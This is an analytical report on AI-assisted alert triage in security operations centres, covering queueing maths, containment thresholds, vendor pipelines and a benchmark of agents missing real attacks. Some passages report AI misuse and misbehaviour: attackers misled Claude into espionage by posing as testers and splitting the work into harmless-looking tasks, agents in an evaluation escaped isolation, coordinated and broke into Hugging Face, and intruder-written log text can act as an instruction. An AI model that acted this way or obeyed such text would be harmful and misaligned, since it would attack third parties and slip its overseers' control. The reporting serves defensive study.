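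Organisations found evidence of the intrusion themselves in 52 per cent of Mandiant's cases, learned of it from outsiders in 34 per cent, and learned of it from the intruders in the other 14 per cent. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, a news report on the same data, organisations that detected an intruder themselves took about nine days, while those that heard from an outsider took a median of 25 days. Containing a machine within seconds of an alert does not help an organisation that gets no alert or closes the one it gets.

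Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to a second group, which may deploy ransomware. The 22 seconds in that headline is the median time between break-in and hand-off in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The time fell because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the initial infection. Such hand-offs occurred in only 9 per cent of Mandiant's investigations. In one of them, about 70 minutes passed between the infection and the second group's first hands-on activity, and a defender could have acted in that time.

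*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) concludes from this that security teams should treat routine malware alerts as high-priority signs of a coming intrusion. The advice makes sense for any real alert, but minor alerts are also the most numerous, and a centre that treated them all as urgent could no longer prioritise its work.

Palo Alto Networks attributes much of the acceleration to AI, and cites a simulated AI-assisted attack in which its staff reached exfiltration in 25 minutes. Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and blames most of them on human and systemic failures. Neither company compares the speed of intruders with and without AI, so their figures can't resolve the disagreement.

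### Attacks run by AI agents

The most detailed account of an AI-run campaign suggests that the agents did more to reduce their operators' work than to shorten each intrusion. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company labelled GTG-1002 and judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

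The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software broke each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless in isolation and assigned them to several copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates from the volume and rhythm of requests, which peaked at several per second, that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

People still approved the main steps. In Anthropic's examples, the AI spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, with two to ten minutes of human work, and two to six hours extracting a database, with five to twenty minutes of human work. Together, these stages would take at least three hours, longer than the fastest quarter of Unit 42's cases took to reach data theft. But one operator could supervise many such attacks at once, so a provider that monitors several of the targets might have to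 respond to all of those attacks on the same night.

The agents also made mistakes that slowed the intruders, who had to check Claude's results for false positives. Some credentials that Claude listed as obtained didn't work, and some findings it labelled as important discoveries were publicly available information.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because of sustained attack activity on its own service. It spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. Its report doesn't mention any target that detected the intrusion first. Anthropic could see requests from every attack the group ran through Claude, which no single victim's SOC could.

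Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI had the best access to the agents' records, but according to its technical report, published in August, it did not discover that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face's disclosure. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated separately and reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

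### How long people take

People cannot read a full alert queue at anything like these speeds. At ten minutes each, the running example's 10,000 daily alerts would take 100,000 minutes, or about 208 eight-hour shifts. An employee who works 220 shifts a year covers about 60 per cent of the days, so the centre would need roughly 346 first-tier analysts, before allowing for breaks, training and sickness. At one minute per alert it would still need 21 shifts a day, and at fifteen minutes it would need 313. The nine people at NCSA had 13,800 alerts a day after automatic blocking. If all nine had done nothing else for eight hours, they could have spent about 19 seconds on each alert.

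Specialist providers rely on software to discard most events and leads. CrowdStrike's hunting service reduces seven trillion events a day to 14 million leads, and sends its customers about 36,000 notifications a year. Reading one day's leads at ten minutes each would take about 292,000 eight-hour shifts. The company also reports that AI agents now trigger leads at 2.5 times the rate people do, which adds to the number of leads whether or not the agents are hostile.

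Having just enough staff isn't sufficient either, because alerts don't arrive at an even pace. In the standard model of a queue with random arrivals and random handling times, a single analyst's average backlog delay is:

average wait = handling time × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*)

Here *u* is the share of time the analyst is busy. With ten-minute alerts, the average wait is 40 minutes when the analyst is busy 80 per cent of the time, and 190 minutes at 95 per cent. If five analysts shared a queue and were each busy 90 per cent of the time, an alert would wait about 15 minutes on average, compared with 90 minutes for one equally busy analyst working alone.

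Bursts of alerts are harder to absorb. Suppose the centre in the running example has enough analysts to be busy 90 per cent of the time, so it can handle about 46 extra alerts an hour. The database intrusion at NCSA set off 1,101 alerts, though not all at once. If that many reached the centre together, the team would need about a day to clear the backlog one alert at a time. In practice, analysts would group similar alerts, but an unrelated alert could still wait behind them for hours.

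Night cover is expensive for small organisations because keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees, working three shifts a day. A centre staffed for 40 hours a week is empty for 76 per cent of the week, and an alert that arrives at five on a Friday afternoon may go unread for 64 hours.

Handovers add to the delay. In the example of the finance clerk's laptop, the suspicious download took place at 02:14. The alert might wait 15 minutes, and triage might take ten. An on-call second-tier analyst might then need 30 minutes to wake up and connect and another 30 to investigate, and the department that owns the laptop might take 15 to agree to isolate it. The centre would then isolate the laptop at 03:54. An intruder with CrowdStrike's average breakout time would have reached another machine at 02:43, and one just fast enough to be in Unit 42's fastest quarter would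 have taken data by 03:26.

These delays are invented, but they show where time can go. Waiting and asking permission take 60 of the 100 minutes, and faster investigation would not shorten either. If the first-tier analyst had authority to isolate a laptop, containment would come at 02:39, four minutes before the average breakout. A centre can therefore gain much of the speed it needs by deciding in advance who has authority to act, as MITRE recommends, without letting software make the decision. This would not help against intruders who break out in seconds, or in centres where nobody is awake to respond.

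### When containment pays

The earlier rule for escalating an alert also works for containment, with different costs. Let *p* again be the probability that the activity is an attack, *L* now the loss that containment would prevent, and *D* the cost of a wrongful interruption. Containment pays when:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p* × (*L* + *D*) > *D*, and therefore:

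*p* > *D* ÷ (*D* + *L*)

Containing an intrusion might prevent a loss of $2 million. If a wrongful interruption costs $20,000, perhaps because a salesperson loses a laptop for a day, containment is worthwhile when the probability of a real intrusion exceeds 20,000 ÷ 2,020,000, or about 1 per cent. If the interruption costs $1 million, because the machine runs a factory or takes customers' orders, the threshold is 33 per cent. Either interruption costs far more than a needless escalation, which only takes up an analyst's time.

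The formula compares containment with doing nothing, but most centres can also wait for a person to check. Compared with waiting, acting at once prevents only the loss that would occur during the check. If checking takes an hour, Unit 42's data suggest that about 22 per cent of the thefts would happen in that time, so the relevant loss falls from $2 million to about $440,000.

| Cost of a wrongful interruption | Threshold if the alternative is to do nothing | Threshold if a person would decide correctly within an hour |
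|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| $20,000 | 1% | 4% |
| $1 million | 33% | 69% |

The right-hand column is rough because it assumes that the whole loss occurs when the data leave, that the hour begins at first access, and that the reviewer makes no mistakes. If the reviewer sometimes dismissed real attacks, immediate containment would be more attractive. At a centre with no night staff, the left-hand column is more accurate overnight.

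In the running example, only 10 of the 10,000 alerts in the queue (0.1 per cent) are real. If software isolated a machine for every alert and each mistake cost $20,000, the 9,990 false alerts would cost about $200 million, while acting on the 10 real ones would save at most $20 million. Triage escalates 100 alerts, of which 8 are real. Isolating all 100 machines would waste $1.84 million and might save $16 million. If each mistake cost $1 million instead, the waste would be $92 million, and an analyst should check each alert before software isolates the machine.

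Even in the favourable case, the saving depends on how many separate intrusions the alerts represent. If the 8 real alerts all come from one intrusion, containment prevents a single $2 million loss, barely more than the $1.84 million wasted on the other 92 machines. Counting each real alert as a separate attack averted would then overstate the saving eightfold.

The rule also needs an actual probability for *p*. A score of 90 out of 100 doesn't necessarily mean that nine in ten such alerts are attacks. A centre can estimate the probability by recording how many past alerts with the same score were attacks. Without that record, it doesn't know whether *p* is above the threshold. Intruders can also exploit a fixed containment rule. If several failed logins disable an account, anyone who knows an executive's username can lock the executive out.

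Palo Alto Networks argues that manual validation and unclear ownership can't keep pace with automated attacks. It recommends giving explicit authority for automated actions such as revoking access tokens or isolating workloads, and would let AI agents carry them out once validated. The company sells products that do this. Its own data give the argument some support, because a fifth of the thefts took less than an hour, but the case is much stronger for reversible actions that cause little disruption than for stopping an important server. Its report also finds that preventable gaps, such as missing controls and excessive permissions, contributed to more than 90 per cent of incidents. Closing those gaps would lower the risk without the wrongful interruptions that automatic containment can cause.

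### When security software was wrong

Adding up the damage from mistakes machine by machine assumes the mistakes are independent. A person who misjudges one alert isolates one laptop, but a faulty rule causes the same error within minutes on every machine that receives it. The best-known failures of security software were of this kind, and most predate AI agents.

On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee distributed an update that caused its software to misidentify svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to run, as a virus. The software quarantined the file on computers running a common version of Windows XP. Many of them restarted repeatedly and lost their network connections, so administrators had to repair machines in person. The software was checking files against a list of known malware, without using AI, and one entry on the list was wrong.

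Microsoft made a milder error on 13 January 2023. An update to Microsoft Defender, the security software built into Windows, changed a rule meant to stop Office macros from calling certain Windows functions. The new version matched ordinary shortcuts and deleted them from desktops, taskbars and Start menus. The programs remained, but many employees could not find them. The error affected only organisations that had set the rule to block rather than just report. Microsoft corrected the rule and published a script that restored some of the missing items. The faulty detection logic was written by hand, and again no AI agent was involved.

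In April 2025 a false alarm locked people out of their accounts. Microsoft had mistakenly logged some users' refresh tokens, the credentials that keep a person signed in, and revoked the tokens as a precaution. The revocation accidentally generated alerts in Entra ID Protection, Microsoft's service for detecting compromised accounts, warning that those users' credentials might have leaked. Some customers' policies then automatically blocked those users because they were rated high risk. The customers' automation worked as designed, but it acted on a false alert from a supplier they had good reason to trust. A more accurate detector at the customer's end would not have helped, because the error did not come from a model misclassifying users' behaviour.

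Machine learning did cause a smaller incident that spring, when legitimate Gmail messages went to Microsoft customers' junk folders. Microsoft traced the error to a model that had classed the messages as too similar to spam. That mail classifier was much simpler than an agent that investigates an alert and chooses a response. Each error also did little harm, because a message is easy to recover from a junk folder.

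On 19 July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike configuration update crashed the company's software, and Windows with it, on about 8.5 million machines by Microsoft's estimate. The outage is often listed with wrongful containments, but the software had not judged anything to be malicious, so it was not one. No AI agent took part either. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix the machines that had already crashed. The case is relevant to containment because software that can isolate or repair a machine needs deep access to it, and a supplier with such access to every customer's computers can break them all at once.

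These incidents show how large a mistake can become when nothing limits the number of machines that software may act on, but they provide little evidence of how often an AI agent would contain the wrong machine. An agent that judges each alert separately may make more varied errors than a faulty rule. But if thousands of customers use the same model, an update could introduce the same flaw for all of them on the same day. A cap on automatic isolations per hour would limit the damage in either case, but it would also slow the response to a real attack that spreads quickly.

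### Official advice on automated response

In May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, with agencies from other countries, published guidance on adopting SIEM and SOAR platforms. They advise organisations to get accurate alerts from the SIEM before adding SOAR, since a badly configured playbook may act against legitimate users or hinder incident responders. They also advise against replacing human responders with SOAR, and warn that both platforms need continual work by skilled staff.

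The agencies wrote about fixed playbooks, but their order of work follows from the threshold, so it applies to AI agents too. Better alerts raise *p*, while automation only shortens the time between the alert and the action. If only 0.1 per cent of a centre's alerts are real and each mistaken isolation costs $20,000, automatic isolation loses money however quickly it happens. Once triage has raised the share of real alerts to 8 per cent, the centre can reasonably let software isolate laptops at night, while still requiring a person's approval to isolate servers that would cost $1 million to interrupt.

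## How does an AI agent triage an alert, and what has it been trusted to do?

The language model in an AI triage agent only reads and writes text. Ordinary software around it supplies the alert, runs the searches the model requests and acts on the model's verdict, for example by closing the alert. A centre that adopts an agent must therefore decide how much of the investigation to leave to the model, and what the software may do with the verdict before a person reviews it.

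### One investigation, step by step

In the earlier example, a Word document on the finance clerk's laptop triggered an alert by causing a file to download from an unfamiliar address. The software first places this alert in the model's context, which is all the text available to the model while it works. It then adds instructions and a description of the available tools, such as a SIEM search. The model has no other information about the case, apart from what it learned in training. If the company's asset list still assigns the laptop to a departed engineer who ran scripts every night, the investigation starts from a false premise.

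The model then writes a search, perhaps for other laptops that contacted the same address in the past day. The search may cover too short a period or name a field that the logs don't use. Either mistake can produce an empty result, which the model may treat as evidence that nothing happened.

The software adds the returned records to the model's context. If 40 other finance laptops contacted the address that night, the model may infer that they all use the same template. It may also overlook one record that differs from the rest, or never receive it because the software cuts long results short. Some records contain text that an intruder wrote, and the model may treat it as an instruction.

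After each result, the model either searches again or stops. An agent that stops as soon as it finds the template never examines the downloaded file, which an intruder may have replaced. Agents can also search for too long. Elastic, which sells SIEM and endpoint software, found that its own security team's agents made up to 19 model calls for work that needed 8. Elastic says the verdicts were still correct and the extra calls only wasted money. After adjustments, the agents used 7 to 9 calls.

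Finally, the model writes a verdict and its reasons, often with a confidence level. It generates the reasons like any other text, so they may cite a record that doesn't exist or make weak evidence sound convincing. Verdicts reported with high confidence aren't necessarily right most of the time.

Small error rates can add up over a long investigation. If each step had a 98 per cent chance of being right and any mistake spoiled the verdict, 85 per cent of verdicts would be sound after 8 steps and 68 per cent after 19. In real investigations, a mistake is less likely to spoil the verdict because a later search can correct an earlier one, but only if the agent continues long enough to run it.

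### How agents differ from rules and classifiers

A fixed rule or playbook collects the same facts every time and always draws the same conclusion from them. A trained classifier, such as a spam filter, learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each fact. Engineers still decide which facts it receives:

score = *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

Each *x* is a fact such as the hour, the program's name or the age of the internet address. If the engineers included no fact about finance templates, the classifier cannot take the template into account. An agent has no fixed list of facts. It chooses each search based on what earlier searches returned, so it may find the template even if nobody foresaw that it would matter.

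This freedom also makes an agent harder to test. An engineer can rerun a classifier on last year's alerts from a stored table of facts. Rerunning an agent requires last year's telemetry in searchable form, because nobody knows in advance what the agent will look for. A second run may also take different steps and reach a different verdict. An agent can misjudge evidence, as a classifier can, but it can also fail to collect it.

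Elastic Security Labs' *From Alert Fatigue to Agentic Response* recommends combining fixed workflows with agents. A workflow can call an agent when a step needs analysis, and an agent can call a workflow to carry out an action such as isolating a machine.

### Elastic's own pipeline

Elastic has described in detail how its security team handles tens of thousands of alerts a month. The account is also marketing, because the team is the first user of the company's products, but it includes enough of the queries and prompts for readers to examine the process.

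The pipeline first tries to close alerts without a model. When an alert comes from a service such as Okta, which manages employees' sign-ins, a workflow runs up to 16 fixed queries to check whether the internet address behind the alert belongs to the company's known infrastructure. One query looks for a low-risk Okta sign-in from the same address in the previous 24 hours, which Elastic takes as a sign that somebody there used a phishing-resistant login method. If any query returns a result, the workflow closes the alert. Elastic prefers queries where they are enough because they are cheap to run, auditable and consistent, whereas a model can invent facts or reason differently from one run to the next.

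Fixed queries can still dismiss attacks. The published Okta query matches the IP address but not the user named in the alert, so one employee's normal sign-in could close an alert about an intruder on the same office connection. A match from any one query closes the alert, so the risks from separate queries add up. If, hypothetically, each of the 16 queries independently matched 0.5 per cent of real attacks, together they would close about 8 per cent (1 − 0.995¹⁶). A centre could measure the true figure for each query by running it on past attacks.

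For the remaining alerts, the workflow gathers background from more than 20 sources into a note. The note covers the user's job and location, their sign-ins over the past week, other alerts from the past 72 hours on the same user, machine or address, and the outcomes of similar cases. The agents therefore start with most of what an analyst would look up and need to run fewer searches.

An Initial Triage agent reads the note and compares the alert with Elastic's published research on attackers. The first line of its answer always states whether the alert is a true or false positive, where it falls on a scale from malicious to benign, and whether the agent's confidence is high or low. If the agent reports a false positive with high confidence, the workflow closes the alert before any person has seen it, typically within a minute of its arrival. Any other answer opens a case. Specialised agents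 then investigate the evidence from machines, cloud services or online applications, and a Final Review agent writes the verdict into the case for an analyst.

Elastic reports that an investigation that took 30 minutes by hand now takes under 3. Thirty minutes is a long time for triage, since first-tier analysts usually have one to fifteen. Elastic says the alerts its Initial Triage agent closes take 15 minutes or more by hand. The 3-minute figure also leaves out the time an analyst spends reading the finished case.

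The gain is large even against a shorter baseline, because software can investigate many alerts at once. Software that takes three minutes per alert would have to run about 21 investigations at a time, on average, to cover the running example's 10,000 daily alerts. Analysts taking ten minutes per alert would need 208 shifts a day.

The cost is also modest. Jewitt, in *Inside Elastic InfoSec's agentic SOC*, puts the cost of investigating a Windows endpoint alert at $0.69 with specialised agents and $3.42 with a single agent that had 14 sets of skills. The comparison drew on 36,822 conversations with the agents. At $0.69 each, 10,000 alerts a day would cost about $2.5 million a year, even if the fixed queries closed none of them. If an analyst costs $100,000 a year, that would pay for 25 analysts, while the centre would need 346 to do the work without agents.

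Time and cost give no information about missed attacks, however. A pipeline that closed every alert on arrival would be faster and cheaper still.

### Why agreement with analysts is not a miss rate

In another post about its security team, Elastic reports that the accuracy of its AI verdicts rose from 60 to 92 per cent without changing the model. The team gave the agents more context, including the engineers' guide to investigating each rule, data on employees who had recently joined or would soon leave, and analysts' reasons for closing cases on the same rule over the previous 30 days. When accuracy was 60 per cent, analysts had stopped reading the AI summaries because reading a wrong one took longer than triaging the case by hand.

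Elastic counts a verdict as correct if it matches the reason the analyst selects when closing the case, so the 92 per cent is a rate of agreement with analysts. Like accuracy, this rate can mislead when attacks are rare. In the running example, a program that dismissed all 100 escalated alerts as false would agree with a perfect analyst 92 per cent of the time and miss all 8 real ones.

More generally, let *A* be the share of cases on which an agent agrees with a perfect analyst, and *b* the share of cases that are real attacks. In the worst case, all the disagreements fall on real attacks, so:

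miss rate ≤ (1 − *A*) ÷ *b*

Among the escalated cases, *b* is 8 per cent, so 99 per cent agreement would guarantee a miss rate of at most 12.5 per cent. In the full queue, where *b* is 0.1 per cent, an agent would have to agree on 99.99 per cent of alerts to guarantee a miss rate of at most 10 per cent.

Elastic's agents are unlikely to be near the worst case. In the mistakes the company describes, they labelled harmless activity as suspicious. But correcting such mistakes raises agreement without catching more attacks, and a less suspicious agent may dismiss more real attacks.

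Analysts also make mistakes, and an agent scored on agreement with them gets credit for repeating those mistakes. Suppose analysts dismiss 2 of 10 alerts about real attacks, and the agent dismisses the same 2 and one more. They agree on 9 of the 10, but the agent's miss rate is 30 per cent. Elastic's design makes shared mistakes more likely, because the agent that searches old cases for patterns is prompted to treat the analysts' conclusions as true. If an analyst wrongly closed an intrusion last week, that record would make the agents more likely to dismiss the next one.

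Analysts can also see the AI's verdict before they choose their own. Elastic's team chat channel now has a button that closes a case and marks the AI as correct in one click. Elastic added the button after the other changes, so it may not explain the rise to 92 per cent, but a hurried click now counts as evidence that the AI was right.

Elastic's post does not include a count of attacks that the agents wrongly labelled false positives. To produce one, the company would have to test the agents on known attacks, or have people re-examine a sample of dismissed alerts without seeing the AI verdict.

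### Four degrees of delegation

The harm from a wrong verdict depends on what the centre lets the software do with it.

| Degree | What the agent does | What a person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise | Collects and explains evidence | Reaches the verdict | Microsoft's Security Copilot at its 2023 announcement |
| Recommend | Proposes a verdict or action | Approves or rejects it | Elastic's AlertZero in Manual mode |
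| Close | Dismisses some alerts | May review them afterwards | Elastic's alert analysis with auto-close switched on |
| Contain | Isolates a machine or disables an account | May reverse the action afterwards | An Elastic agent with access to an isolation workflow |

In the first half of 2025, CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Google each announced agents that go beyond summarising alerts and reach their own verdicts on some of them. In Elastic's products, a customer can move from one degree of autonomy to the next by changing a setting.

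Elastic's *Journey to AlertZero* describes an alert-analysis feature in version 9.5 of the company's security software. The feature labels each alert as a true positive, a false positive or inconclusive, and adds a note with its reasons and a confidence score. It closes an alert only if the customer has turned on auto-close and the alert is labelled a false positive with a confidence score above a threshold the customer sets. Elastic advises customers to compare the labels with their analysts' decisions before enabling auto-close, one rule at a time.

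Elastic also advises them to watch "true-positive escapes", real attacks whose alerts the feature closes, more closely than queue length. This is the right priority, but the comparison with analysts' decisions will reveal only the escapes that the analysts would have caught.

Elastic's version 9.6 adds AlertZero, a set of agents for triage, hunting, forensics and writing detection rules. Help Net Security's *Elastic puts AI agents to work on the SOC alert backlog* (2026) reports that six of them were available as a technical preview in November 2026. The agents can propose actions such as closing a false positive or isolating a machine. In Manual mode, an analyst must approve each action. In Assisted mode, agents can investigate detection rules and gaps in coverage on their own, but still need approval to change anything. Supervised mode permits selected actions without approval, and analysts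 review the results afterwards.

When an analyst approves an action, the software runs it with that analyst's privileges and records it as the analyst's decision. A centre that later uses these records to count human and AI decisions could overestimate how much thought people gave to the decisions. Elastic's one-click button raises the same problem, because the agent formally only recommends but is in effect closing the case if the analyst has stopped checking.

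A security operations centre is less likely to notice when an agent wrongly closes an alert than when it wrongly isolates a machine, even though closing an alert seems the milder step. An employee whose laptop loses its connection will usually phone the help desk within the hour. A wrongly closed alert prompts no such call, and the intruder can carry on working.

Elastic's own team has been fairly cautious about letting AI close cases. A post listed on *Maggie Musquez*, an Elastic automation engineer's author page, describes how the team decided to let AI close 12 per cent of cases on its own, and breaks down the AI's accuracy at each confidence level. A centre needs such a breakdown to set a sensible threshold, but "accuracy" must mean more than agreement with analysts. The 12 per cent excludes alerts that the pipeline closes before opening a case.

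Elastic's long-term aim is more ambitious. Mike Nichols, who runs its security business, told the technology news site SiliconANGLE (*Alert Zero and the AI-powered SOC*, 2026) that agents and analysts should reduce the queue until only validated attacks remain. Analysts would then spend their time on real intrusions, but would rarely come across a wrongly dismissed alert in their ordinary work.

### Evidence that agents help analysts

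The best evidence of benefit among these vendor-linked claims is a randomised experiment by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body. The experiment, reported in *Beyond the Hype* (2025), compared analysts working with and without an agent from Dropzone AI, which sells AI analysts for security operations centres. Analysts with the agent finished simulated investigations 45 to 61 per cent faster and were 22 to 29 per cent more accurate.

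According to IT Brief New Zealand, the researchers randomly assigned 148 participants with varied experience of SOC and incident-response work to the two groups. They scored each investigation against an ideal answer modelled by experts. Dropzone AI adds that everyone completed two scenarios and that the control group worked manually with Amazon's GuardDuty, a threat-detection service, and Microsoft's Sentinel, a SIEM.

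Random assignment makes it unlikely that the agent's users were better analysts to begin with. Scoring answers against an expert's is also a stronger test than counting how often they agree with whoever closed the case. If the accuracy gain is relative, an analyst who would have scored 60 out of 100 alone would score about 73 to 77 with the agent.

Two scenarios are a narrow sample of a centre's work, however, and a tool that performs well on them may do worse on others. The control group also had to gather evidence by hand, so some of the benefit might come from having the evidence in one place, which a fixed workflow like Elastic's could also provide.

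Dropzone had a commercial interest in the result. It supported the project as a corporate member of the Alliance, and the press release from the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) presents the report as the work of both organisations, but Dropzone calls the study independent. The Alliance's analysts interpreted the data, and the Alliance says Dropzone did not influence the findings. Dropzone's interest is still a reason to want another group to replicate the study, especially because its product was the only one tested.

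The study focused on escalated alerts "where humans are needed to validate a malicious finding", according to the report as quoted in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025). It therefore tested people who had an agent's help with cases that somebody had already judged worth investigating. It did not test an agent that closes alerts by itself, so it does not measure how often one would dismiss real attacks.

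Most of the work in a SOC's queue comes before that stage. The 100 escalated alerts in the running example would take 50 hours a day at 30 minutes each. Cutting that by 45 to 61 per cent would save 22.5 to 30.5 hours, or about three or four shifts. Even if the agent sped up the first reading of all 10,000 alerts by as much, 81 to 115 of the 208 daily shifts would remain, still far more than most centres can staff. To get through the whole queue, such a centre would have to let the agent close most alerts without human review. The benefit would then depend on how many of those closed alerts were real attacks.

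## When does a triage agent close a real attack?

AI triage agents are most likely to close a real attack when their searches return nothing. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built a test called ALERT-BENCH and had five versions of an agent investigate the same 1,247 alerts. Every version dismissed at least 40.4 per cent of the alerts that belonged to an attack. Other tests report far fewer misses, but they supply the relevant logs, so the model skips the search, where many of the mistakes in ALERT-BENCH began.

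### A test that includes the search

An agent in ALERT-BENCH receives one alert and must find everything else itself, as an analyst would. The researchers replayed four days of publicly available company telemetry into Wazuh, a working SIEM. Another group had already labelled the events of a staged attack in that telemetry, and the researchers matched the resulting alerts to those labels, which the agent never sees. The agent can look up related alerts, search for a user or an address, count alerts over a period, look for spikes and rare combinations, and check which machine an identifier belongs to. It must then escalate or dismiss the alert and give a reason.

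The attack caused 225 of the 1,247 alerts, nearly all of them in its opening stage. Directory enumeration, in which software requests many guessed page addresses to see which exist, caused 126. A scan for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites, caused 94. Three came from a scan for network services, and two from the intruder gaining administrator rights. Most of the 1,022 benign alerts reported successful mail logins, encrypted connections or generic network events.

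All five versions used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, with the same tools. They differed in how the software organised the model's reasoning.

| Method | How it works | Most tool calls allowed | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches, then gives a verdict | 3 | 40.4% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its verdict | 7 | 51% |
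| ReAct | Chooses each search in light of the last result | 5 | 52% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 15 | 54.2% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then answers its own checking questions | 10 | 70.2% |

The figures for Self-Refine and ReAct follow from other counts in the paper. Direct-Prompt, the simplest and cheapest method, missed the fewest attacks. It used about 5,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) per alert, while Chain-of-Verification used about 33,000 and missed 67 more attack alerts. At the paper's prices, 10,000 alerts a day would cost about $160 with Direct-Prompt and $1,070 with the most expensive method.

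Tsegai and colleagues found that when a method had the model reconsider its own verdict, as two did, the review changed more correct verdicts to wrong ones than wrong ones to correct. They also found that ReAct's additional searches often returned nothing, which made a dismissal more likely. They don't conclude that extra computation is harmful in itself.

Most of the attack alerts in the sample were easy to separate from the benign ones. Two rules that flag requests rejected by a web server produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no benign ones, so a filter that escalated every alert from those rules would have missed only 2 per cent of the attack alerts. Few real centres could use such a filter, because broken links and stray bots set off the same rules on public websites. Only three attack alerts had a log line that matched a harmless one in everything but the time and process number.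 An agent that searched well and knew what was normal on that network could therefore probably have found the evidence for most of the other 222.

### What an empty search is worth

ReAct dismissed 69 of 70 attack alerts (98.6 per cent) when its searches returned no records, compared with 47 of 155 (30.3 per cent) when at least one search returned something. Direct-Prompt dismissed 80.0 per cent and 27.6 per cent in the same two situations. The other three methods dismissed at least 88 per cent of attack alerts when their searches found nothing.

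An empty result means only that no record matched one particular search. How much it says about an attack depends on how often the same search would come back empty in each case:

likelihood ratio of an empty result = P(empty | attack) ÷ P(empty | harmless)

Suppose the agent investigating the finance clerk's laptop searches for other laptops that contacted the unfamiliar address and finds none. If a template used across the department had caused the download, the search might find none only 5 per cent of the time. If an intruder had targeted this clerk alone, it might find none 80 per cent of the time. Finding none therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by 16 (80 divided by 5), so the agent would be wrong to treat it as reassuring.

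Suppose the agent looks up an address in a list of known malicious addresses and finds nothing. That might happen for 99 per cent of harmless addresses and 90 per cent of addresses that intruders set up last week. The ratio of the second rate to the first is about 0.9, so finding nothing is almost no evidence that the address is harmless.

Empty searches in ALERT-BENCH did little to distinguish attacks from benign alerts. Across the five methods, agents dismissed the alert without finding any records in 211 of 1,125 investigations of attack alerts (18.8 per cent) and 937 of 5,110 investigations of benign alerts (18.3 per cent), a ratio of 1.02. About 82 per cent of these dismissals were correct, but dismissing alerts at random would have been correct about as often, because 82 per cent of all alerts in the sample were benign.

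An agent can also close a real attack because some of its searches returned nothing, even when others returned results. ReAct escalated 86.5 per cent of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but 11.9 per cent after two came back empty.

These figures are correlations, and some alerts may both be hard to judge and have few related records. Tsegai and colleagues offer the benign alerts as a control, since finding no records changed the dismissal rate for those alerts by at most 2.8 percentage points. The control is weak because some methods already dismissed nearly every benign alert and had little room to dismiss more.

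A comparison of two methods on the same alerts is more persuasive. Direct-Prompt and ReAct both found records for 120 attack alerts, of which Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct 79, a small difference. ReAct found no records for about 70 attack alerts, compared with 55 for Direct-Prompt, which accounts for much of ReAct's higher miss rate.

Empty searches don't explain all the misses. Of the 602 wrong dismissals across the five methods, 391 came after at least one search had returned records. ReAct missed 30 per cent of the attack alerts for which it found records. Sometimes the record a search returns adds nothing new. In a second recording, AIDA, a more elaborate system by the same researchers, searched for a page address that the intruder's software had requested only once. The search returned only the original alert, which AIDA then dismissed. Directory enumeration tries a different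 address each time, so a search for the machine sending the requests would probably have revealed the enumeration.

Better instructions may prevent many of these mistakes. While building AIDA, the researchers tested a single GPT-4.1 agent that they had told to treat dismissal as the riskier decision, to try other searches when the first ones found little, and not to treat a lack of supporting events as proof that an alert was benign. In a sample of 300 alerts, this agent caught 50 of the 54 that belonged to the attack and needlessly escalated five. It missed about 7 per cent of the attack alerts, so the 40 per cent miss rate is not a fixed limit of GPT-4.1.

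The improvement may be smaller elsewhere. The researchers had adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording. The instructions also mention scans as a case where the alert may be the only sign of an attack, and that describes almost every attack alert in the test. The software around the agent also organised the evidence differently, so the new wording may not account for all of the improvement.

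### Searching before closing an alert

An agent should have better evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it, because an escalated alert gets a second reading and a dismissed one usually doesn't. The five methods made roughly the same number of tool calls before either decision, with the ratio of calls before a dismissal to calls before an escalation ranging from 0.86 to 1.25.

The gap is clearer among searches that returned records. ReAct averaged 0.92 such searches before dismissing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one. Chain-of-Verification averaged 1.68 and 2.55, and Self-Consistency 2.84 and 3.66. Self-Refine had a smaller difference in the same direction, and Direct-Prompt had none. Four of the five methods therefore retrieved less evidence before closing alerts than before escalating them. None of the five designs required a more complete investigation before a dismissal.

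Equal effort can be reasonable, because some benign alerts are easy. A successful login from an employee's usual computer may need only one search, and averages over hundreds of such alerts can hide careful work on the difficult ones. But the earlier rule for escalation suggests that the default should favour dismissal much less than it did. If a missed attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless escalation, an agent should dismiss an alert only when the odds of an attack are below 1 to 1,000. In ALERT-BENCH the odds start at 225 to 1,022. The agent could therefore escalate an alert without searching, but to dismiss one it would need evidence that cut those odds by a factor of about 220. A search with a likelihood ratio of about 1 leaves the odds almost unchanged.

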